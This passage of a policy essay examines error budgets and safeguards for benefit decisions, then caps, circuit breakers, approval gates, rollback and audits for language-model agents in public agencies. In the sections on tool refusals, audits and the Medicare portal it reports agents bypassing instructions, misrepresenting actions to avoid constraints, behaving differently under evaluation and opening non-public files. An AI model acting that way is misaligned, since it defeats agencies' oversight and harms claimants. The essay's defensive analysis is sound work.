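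The best reply is that the budget should govern only what the agency does next, such as whether it may expand, and is no defence against anyone's claim. The 40th person wrongly suspended in a month is owed the same correction, repayment and compensation as the 101st. Offices staffed by people also make some wrong decisions every month, so if expecting errors were enough to violate people's rights, no government could run a benefit system. On this view, people have a right to a careful decision and a full remedy if it is wrong, since nobody can promise infallible decisions.

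That remedy is incomplete because a sample identifies only a few of the people wronged. If the agency doesn't search for the others, most people wronged within the error budget will get nothing unless they complain.

Some actions should have an error budget of zero. Google distinguishes a fault that hides users' profile pictures from one that shows their private contacts to strangers, and says shutting down the whole service would be appropriate for the second. An agency could likewise halt after a single error whose harm it can't undo, such as wrongly ending someone's cover in the middle of medical treatment. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a limit of one weighted failure per 1,000 requests for AI systems that inform critical decisions such as lending or medical triage. That would allow the agency 10 wrongful suspensions a month instead of 100, but the objection about rights would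 still apply.

### Who bears the errors

An agency can stay within its total error budget while a small group bears a disproportionate share of the harm. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 suspensions concern people with irregular earnings, and 12% of those are wrong, compared with 0.5% of the rest. Each group then has 48 wrongful suspensions. The total of 96 is within the budget, but a suspension in the smaller group is 24 times as likely to be wrong.

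deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, gives the condition under which a group's high error rate stays hidden:

group's share of decisions < (limit − others' error rate) ÷ (group's error rate − others' error rate)

Here the right-hand side is (1 − 0.5) ÷ (12 − 0.5), or 4.3%, and the group makes up 4% of suspensions.

The agency can give each group its own error budget and its own audit sample. It still has to name the groups beforehand, so it may overlook one.

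### Spending the budget on purpose

Google treats its reliability target as "both a minimum and a maximum", because a service that is far more reliable than necessary could have changed faster. Developers with plenty of error budget left can take more risks. A benefits manager who applied the same reasoning might skip the payroll check on one more batch in the last week of the month because the budget still allowed 60 wrongful suspensions.

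An agency can prevent this by letting the budget stop an expansion but never authorise one. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI systems that review computer code, adopts a similar rule. It argues that a low error rate shouldn't qualify a system for more autonomy, because the system's makers measure the rate themselves and can lower it by discarding doubtful claims without improving the system. The paper also withdraws an earlier, stronger claim that no error rate could be low enough when mistakes are serious, on the grounds that even an irreversible loss is finite. An agency that followed this rule would require separate evidence for each expansion, such as a reviewed trial batch, and would treat a deliberate wrongful decision as misconduct however much of the budget remained.

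Even then, a manager at 0.8% has little reason to aim for 0.4%. The agency could lower the limit each year to the best rate it has achieved, but that would give managers a reason not to do too well.

Agencies can also avoid the limits of an error budget by starting again. deVadoss shows that a firm can withdraw a failing system and re-enter, getting another chance to pass its audit each time. If an unacceptable system has a 5% chance of passing each audit, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. A benefits agency could similarly close a campaign and call its successor phase two. deVadoss proposes one fixed budget for the whole firm, which the firm can divide among its systems. All his numerical evidence comes from simulations, but the calculation above doesn't depend on them.

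### When the rule is unlawful

No error rate is acceptable when the rule itself is unlawful. An error budget would not have detected the problem with Australia's Robodebt scheme if reviewers had judged its debts by the department's own rules.

Defenders of error budgets can fully accept this objection. A budget covers mistakes in applying a lawful rule, so the process must be lawful before it runs at all. Serious legal doubt should stop new decisions even if the agency has used none of its error budget. It is hard to settle who should judge whether the doubt is serious, since Robodebt's officials had legal warnings and did not act on them. An independent lawyer with the power to order a halt would help more than any count of errors.

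### Tolerances that governments already use

Governments do state tolerances for error, mostly for money. The nearest American equivalent to an error budget is the tolerable improper payment rate, the level of wrong payments that senior managers accept because reducing it would cost too much or obstruct the programme. The CFO Council's *Optimizing Payment Integrity Activities* (2021), an optional guide for federal agencies, puts the burden on each agency to prove that it should tolerate an error. Under the guide, benefits that the law requires an agency to pay during an appeal are not improper payments, even if the person loses.

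The guide's cost-benefit method can produce a tolerable rate of 0% for underpayments. Because the money belongs to the beneficiary, the method treats paying it as no loss to the agency, and it counts the economic activity that the spending generates as a benefit. The CFO Council cautions that this result depends on the assumptions and concerns only cost-effectiveness. Still, an agency that adopted the 0% rate would have to justify every underpayment it left uncorrected.

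| Tolerance | What it measures | What happens when an agency exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable improper payment rate | Wrong payments that cost too much to prevent | The agency has to show improvement in other ways |
| 10% limit in US payment law | Estimated improper payments in a programme | The agency sends plans and reports to the budget office and Congress |
| Materiality in public audit | Errors large enough to affect a reader's view of the accounts | The auditor qualifies the opinion on the accounts |

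Auditors check the first two limits in an annual review, according to a guide from CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general. Neither limit stops any decisions. In fiscal 2025, 19 of the 64 programmes that reported estimates had rates of at least 10%, and six were above 25%, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO's *Improper Payments* (2026) identified seven agencies whose programmes had stayed at or above 10% for two to four years running. Five of them lacked adequate written procedures for sending the required reports on time. The 6% threshold for food benefits has stronger consequences, but they affect states' budgets rather than the decisions themselves.

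Materiality is an even poorer guide to wrongful suspensions. Auditors often set the threshold at around 1% of spending, which would be £133 million for the £13.3 billion that HMRC paid in Child Benefit in 2024–25. *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* (Dunton, 2025) reports that HMRC's estimate of fraud and error is about £270 million, or 2%, which is above that threshold. If 14,000 eligible families each went ten weeks without £40 a week, the total would be £5.6 million, far below it. Auditors can also treat a small sum as material because of its nature, for example when a payment is unlawful, which is closer to how a court would see a wrongful suspension.

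No agency appears to have adopted an error budget for decisions about people. Ministers probably find it hard to announce that, say, 100 wrongful suspensions a month are acceptable, even if the true number is already higher. HMRC came fairly close in its restart. It told MPs in March 2026 that it would keep case numbers low until May while it made sure the revised process worked, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers. But it doesn't seem to have published an error rate at which it would stop again.

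## Language-model agents in public agencies

The faults in Robodebt, the Medicaid renewals and HMRC's Child Benefit campaign came from fixed rules, matched data and staff who followed written guidance. A language-model agent instead chooses its steps as it works. It consists of a language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, and tools that connect it to other programs, such as a claims database or an email account. The model picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next one until it has finished the task.

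Caps, circuit breakers and audits rely on four properties of rule engines that are weaker in language-model agents: the same input gives the same output, staff can count the decisions, a fault has one cause, and the process stops when someone switches it off.

### Assistants that draft and agents that act

Most of the systems that governments have officially described answer questions or write drafts. Britain has tested its GOV.UK Chat assistant in two public pilots. More than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Another British programme helps public sector software teams adopt AI coding assistants (CDDO, *Join AI Engineering Lab and help shape the future of digital government*, 2026). Australia's Digital Transformation Agency uses Microsoft Copilot,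 according to its transparency statement.

These tools can still cause systematic errors. A letter-drafting assistant makes automated decisions, in the broad sense, if officials sign nearly every letter. A coding assistant can write a mistake into a rule engine, which will then repeat it in every case.

Agents that take actions are at an earlier stage. A planned GOV.UK assistant will run on a model from the American company Anthropic, which calls the system "agentic" and says it will guide people through government processes, starting with help finding work. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* says the federal government is only beginning to encounter such systems. It recommends them mainly for narrow internal tasks, with public servants making the final decisions. No government appears to have announced an agent that ends people's benefits or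 claims debts from them on its own.

### Guidance published in 2026

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests that organisations consider dropping a low-value process instead of automating it. Taken literally, this advice rules out using agents for adverse actions such as stopping a family's income, which is neither low-risk nor free of sensitive data.

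A Government of Canada guide asks departments to cap how often an agent can act, restrict the data it can reach and give it read-only access by default. A person should confirm any action that changes a record, spends money or sends something, unless its likely impact is demonstrably low and staff can trivially reverse the action. The switch that stops the agent must be outside the agent, and the agent's actions must be logged in a system it can't change. The guide gives no figure for a rate limit, so each department has to choose its own.

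The guide also proposes measuring the time to pause an agent, the time to fix the problem and the number of cases affected. These are close to the terms of the blast radius formula, but the list omits the time taken to notice the problem. A department could pause an agent within a minute of noticing an error that had already gone on for two months.

The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added agents to Australia's technical standard for government AI in June. Under its *Agentic AI addendum statements*, agencies must design fail-safes such as automatic rollback, set minimum technical requirements for kill switches, and allow people to intervene before irreversible or high-risk actions. Agencies "should" also keep approvals for high-impact tools, but this is not mandatory.

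IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. The framework includes a section on bounding risk by defining each agent's limits and permissions. The revision added case studies on systems with several agents and on automation bias, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

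### Outputs that vary

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for users. Eight worried about whether they could reproduce an agent's behaviour. One had replaced a structured keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries, and found that it adapted better "at a cost of repeatability". The interviews covered only one company and no benefits offices, but the same difficulty would affect a benefits office in at least three ways.

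Testing an agent takes longer than testing a rule engine, which will handle a test case correctly every time if it does so once. If an agent mishandles a case in 5% of runs, a single test has a 95% chance of missing the problem. The agency would have to run the case 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Errors can also depend on how people write. Suppose two claimants left work on the same day. One writes "I stopped work on 3 March" and the other "my last shift was the Monday after the school holidays". A rule engine receives the date from a form, while an agent may have to work it out from a letter. If the agent makes more mistakes with informal letters, the people who write them will be harmed more often. Before launch, the agency could reword the same invented case in 20 ways and check whether the outcome changes.

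The third difficulty is finding everyone a fault has affected. With a rule engine, staff can correct the rule, run it again on old cases and compare the results. Running an agent again may give a different answer for reasons that have nothing to do with the fault, so the agency needs a record of what the agent did. The Government of Canada recommends logging the name of each tool, the time, the outcome and the type of information sent, but the exact values only when oversight, security or the programme's integrity requires them. At least one of these reasons will always apply to adverse actions, because staff cannot restore a payment from a log that omits the old amount.

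### Copies of one model

An agency's agents may all run on the same model, so their errors can vary from case to case and still share a cause. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that agents may be copies of a single base model and counts this as an advantage because it makes coordination easier. It also argues that several layers of defence are robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated. The paper is a theoretical proposal about future networks of agents, but these two points conflict when an agency uses one copy of a model to check another, because the copies' failures may be correlated.

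An agency can measure the overlap before relying on such a check. It gives both models 1,000 yes-or-no cases that reviewers have already settled. Suppose the first model gets 40 wrong and the second gets 50 wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in about:

1,000 × 4% × 5% = 2 cases

Suppose an agency uses a second model to check a model that makes 40 errors. If both models are wrong in only 2 of those cases, the second catches 38 errors. If both are wrong in 20, it catches only 20. Each model's accuracy is the same in both situations, so the agency can't tell from accuracy figures alone whether the second model is a useful check. A model from another supplier may share fewer of the first one's errors, but the agency should test that too.

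When agents share a model, one change to it can affect all of them on the same day. The Government of Canada tells departments to reassess the risks when an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change. A new model version should also prompt a reassessment, and every decision should be labelled with the model version and instructions used to make it. Staff can then recall the decisions made under a faulty version.

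### What a cap should count

A cap on the number of tasks does little to limit damage, because one task can contain dozens of actions. While handling a single request, an agent might read eight records, change an address, suspend a payment and mistakenly email 3,000 people. A cap on all actions would be too restrictive, because harmless look-ups would use it up.

Long tasks also give errors more chances to occur. Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers, 19 of whom raised the problem of inaccuracy and said agents make it worse because errors compound over successive steps. One developer set a minimum of 80% for an agent's performance, and thought an agent below this level would harm the system it was meant to help. The effect of this minimum depends on whether it applies to each step or to the whole task. If it applies to each step, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task, a ten-step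 task succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8^10). For the whole task to succeed 80% of the time, each step must succeed about 97.8% of the time. Agents can sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, so real results may be better.

Limits on adverse actions should count the people affected, since that is what matters to the public. The payment system should keep this count and refuse any adverse action that would exceed the limit, whichever agent requests it. Knight Capital's loss shows why the count belongs there, since the firm checked orders entering its router but had no adequate control on the orders leaving it.

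An agent may take an adverse action that does not look like one. In an illustrative case in the Government of Canada's guide, an agent that drafts replies for a service desk starts closing requests because some reply actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a request as resolved, leaving some clients with incomplete service. A cap on refusals would not cover these closures, so the agency has to count changes in a person's situation, including requests closed without an answer.

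Engineers often propose a separate budget for each session, meaning one run of an agent on a task. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes rate limits and budgets for agents that run computer systems. Such a budget might cover money, computing time or the number of steps. It stops a runaway loop, but the total it allows depends on how many agents run at once:

most actions per day = sessions × agents per session × actions allowed per agent

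With 200 sessions a day, each run by one agent limited to 30 actions, the maximum is 6,000 actions a day. Some agents can start helper agents for parts of a task. If each agent starts five helpers, each with its own budget of 30 actions, the maximum rises to 200 × 6 × 30 = 36,000. A helper should therefore draw on the budget of the agent that started it. Even a shared budget does little to protect claimants if it limits only computing time, because suspending a benefit takes one short request.

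### When a tool refuses

A software circuit breaker cuts off a service that keeps failing, such as an address checker, and it also works well for an agent's tools. Refusals need different treatment from failures, because a refusal means that the agent has requested something it isn't allowed to do, not that a tool is broken.

An agent whose request is refused may look for another way to complete its task, whereas a rule engine stops or repeats the request. The Australian Signals Directorate says an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might disable security updates to avoid restarts. It also warns that agents may bypass their instructions to achieve an objective, and that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid constraints. In a public agency, an agent told to close cases might reject a claimant's evidence if it is blocked from suspending the claimant's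 benefit.

Circuit breakers for agents have to count refusals across all the tools in a session. If each tool's breaker trips only after five refusals in a row, an agent could be refused three times by each of four tools, 12 times in total, without tripping any of them. For adverse actions, one refusal is enough reason to pause the session and alert a person. The Government of Canada's illustrative agent does this when it attempts to close a request.

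Advice in Australia's standard could undermine a cap. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends fallbacks for when a tool fails, times out or has a rate limit. It is sensible for an agent to switch to a second address service if the first breaks down. But if a tool for suspending payments has reached its limit, switching to another way of suspending them defeats the purpose of the limit, so the only safe fallback is to wait or pass the case to staff.

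Circuit breakers on individual agents can miss a fault that all the agents share. Suppose an agency runs 50 agents, and the payment system normally refuses an average of one request a day from each. A control chart for counts sets each agent's daily limit at 1 + 3 × √1 = 4 refusals. If a faulty new version of the model doubles the average to two, only two or three agents exceed their limit on a typical day, and the rest continue. The total rises from about 50 to about 100, well above its limit of 50 + 3 × √50 ≈ 71, so a breaker on the total would almost certainly trip on the first day.

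There is a case for halting agents in tiers. One refused adverse action pauses the session, an unusual number of refusals pauses the agent, and an unusual total across agents that use the same model version pauses all of them. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends a "control tower" that monitors all of an agency's agents centrally and can automate incident response. It also requires agencies to monitor their agents continuously, and suggests tracking the sequence of actions and the errors that tools return, which would supply the counts.

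Some proposed circuit breakers use the model's own confidence as a signal. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* gives the example of a medical system that halts if its confidence falls below 85% or its error rate exceeds 2%. For an agency, confidence is a weaker signal than error rate, because a model that misreads a rule may be confident every time.

### A measured design

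Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, tested one combination of safeguards on a small cloud system that imitates a social network. They introduced five kinds of fault, such as a memory leak, 100 times each, and let a language model choose the repairs. They measured the damage rate, which is the share of previously healthy services that got worse after a repair.

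| Method | Damage rate | Faults repaired within five minutes | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts freely | 25.6% | 64.0% | 0% |
| Fixed, hand-written rules | 19.8% | 66.0% | 0% |
| The model chooses from five kinds of repair | 14.2% | 78.0% | 0% |
| Five kinds of repair, a simulation and an approval gate | 5.2% | 87.4% | 35.0% |

More than half of the reduction in damage came from the short list of permitted repairs, which is also the safeguard that takes the fewest resources and needs no reviewers. The full design also tried each repair on a simulated copy of the system, estimated how many services it would harm and sent the riskier repairs to a person. These steps added about eight seconds per action.

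The gate works by calculating a rollback confidence for each action:

rollback confidence = 1 − (blast radius ÷ largest blast radius among the options) × (1 − reversibility)

The researchers scored actions for reversibility on a scale from 0 to 1, giving 0.90 to undoing a configuration change and 0.10 to restarting a service. The software carries out any action that scores at least 0.6 and refers the others.

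An agency should not copy this formula unchanged, because it divides the number of people each action affects by the number the largest option affects. Suppose an agent considers suspending the claims of 3,000 people or permanently ending the claims of 1,000. Ending the claims has a reversibility of 0, but its blast radius is only 1/3, so it scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and goes ahead without approval. Dividing by a fixed number of people, such as 10, would prevent this.

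Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the harm rate from 12% to below 2%, but the share of actions sent to people rose from 5% to 80%, and the share of faults repaired fell from 94% to 65%. Removing the gate entirely lowered the repair rate by 14 to 20 points, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that loosening it until almost everything passed raised the rate. The test also covered only one demonstration system, and a web service is much easier to simulate than a family's finances.

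Most of the other designs are only proposals. Podala Narasimha states that his framework comes with no measurements of attacks stopped or time added. Interviews by Lee and colleagues suggest that practice isn't far ahead, since developers lacked mature controls and reliable ways to test whether the ones they had worked. Developers mostly reduced risk by giving agents less freedom and were reluctant to add safeguards that delayed a product or lowered its value.

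### Approval for irreversible actions

Asking a person to approve only the actions that can't be undone keeps the number of requests manageable. Huang and Zhou propose that software block some actions outright, allow low-risk ones and send the rest to a person. They warn that too many requests produce "approval fatigue", in which people click approve without thinking.

If agents take 1,000 actions a day that change something, and the gate refers 35% of them to people, reviewing those 350 actions at five minutes each takes 29 hours a day, or about four full-time staff. At the strictest threshold in the cloud experiment, the gate would refer 800 actions, which would need about nine staff. A manager with two reviewers will either loosen the gate or get hasty approvals.

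Another weakness of the rule is that a series of reversible actions can have an irreversible result. Suppose an agent updates a claimant's address from an old document, sends a letter asking for evidence and suspends the payment when no reply arrives. Staff can reverse each step, but the letter went to the wrong house and the claimant finds out only when the rent is due. Approval should therefore depend on how the whole sequence affects the person. The Canadian rule comes closer to this than a rule that covers only irreversible actions, because it requires confirmation unless the impact is both low and reversible.

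### Undoing an agent's work

An agency can pair each tool an agent uses with an undo action. An agent that suspends payments would also have a tested way to resume them, and any tool without an undo action would need approval to run. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes software that saves the previous state before an agent deletes or overwrites something. In the reported test, a separate checker blocked 98.9% of 280 deliberately harmful requests, but this result doesn't measure how well the undo function works.

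Restoring a saved copy can cause errors. Suppose an agent wrongly changes a claim on Monday and the claimant reports a new baby on Tuesday. If staff restore the copy saved before the agent's change on Wednesday, the baby disappears from the record. To avoid this, the agency has to reverse only the agent's changes, which again requires a log with exact values.

An agent halted in the middle of a task may have suspended a payment but not yet sent the letter explaining why. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* describes kill switches and rollback as ways to restore "the last known safe state". For a benefit claim, that is normally the state in which the person was still receiving money. Ordinary software should carry out the reversal, since an agent that has just gone wrong can't be relied on to repair its own work. The kill switch should also cut the agent's access to the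 payment system, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this about two months later, in August, and the Australian government learned of it about three months later, in September. Both delays matter because OpenAI could stop its agent, but only the government could check its own records and tell anyone affected.

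The agent didn't belong to the agency, so no budget, circuit breaker or approval gate on the government's own agents would have applied to it. Only controls on the agency's own portal could have raised an alarm or limited what any visitor reached. These could include a daily cap on how many non-public files one account can open and an alert whenever a new kind of user opens one. If the government had known in August, it would have had an extra month to respond, which is a reason to require developers to report such events within days.

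The case also complicates reversible-first design, which usually treats reading a record as a harmless early step. An agency can't undo a disclosure the way it can restore a payment. Read-only access prevents an agent from changing a claim but doesn't limit what it can read, so access to sensitive records needs its own cap.

### Audits, personal limits and error budgets

Public agencies that already audit random samples of their decisions need to change little to cover language-model agents, because random selection doesn't depend on how a decision was made. Sampling also has an advantage over testing before launch. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. If a public agency draws its sample after the decisions have taken effect, nothing in a case shows the agent that the case will be checked.

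The agency should draw its audit sample from a list of every person whose record an agent opened, because the agent's own report of its decisions could omit requests it closed without an answer. For each case, reviewers should check both whether the outcome was right and whether the agent stayed within its permissions. An agent could correctly end a claim after reading a neighbour's medical file, and a review of outcomes alone would miss the violation. The Government of Canada suggests that experts occasionally do an agent's tasks by hand and compare the results, which works as a blind re-decision and keeps staff in practice.

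Limits on what one person can lose work unchanged for language-model agents, provided the payment system enforces them. The limit has to cover the total deducted by all agents, since two agents could otherwise each deduct the maximum from the same person.

An error budget arguably suits agents better than it suits rule engines. Google designed it to govern changes to software, and an agent changes whenever someone edits its instructions, adds a tool or adopts a new model. When the budget runs out, the agency can freeze these changes and stop adverse actions until the error rate falls. The agency may not be able to return to the previous version of the model, because the supplier may have withdrawn it.

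An agency can avoid some of these difficulties by having the agent read the letters and collect the facts, a person or a second source confirm the ones that matter, and a rule engine make the decision. Staff can then rerun the decision on the recorded facts and get the same result. Mistakes in reading the letters remain, but reviewers can check a date against a payslip more easily than they can reconstruct why an agent ended a claim. The agency gives up some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive, and someone still has to confirm the facts.
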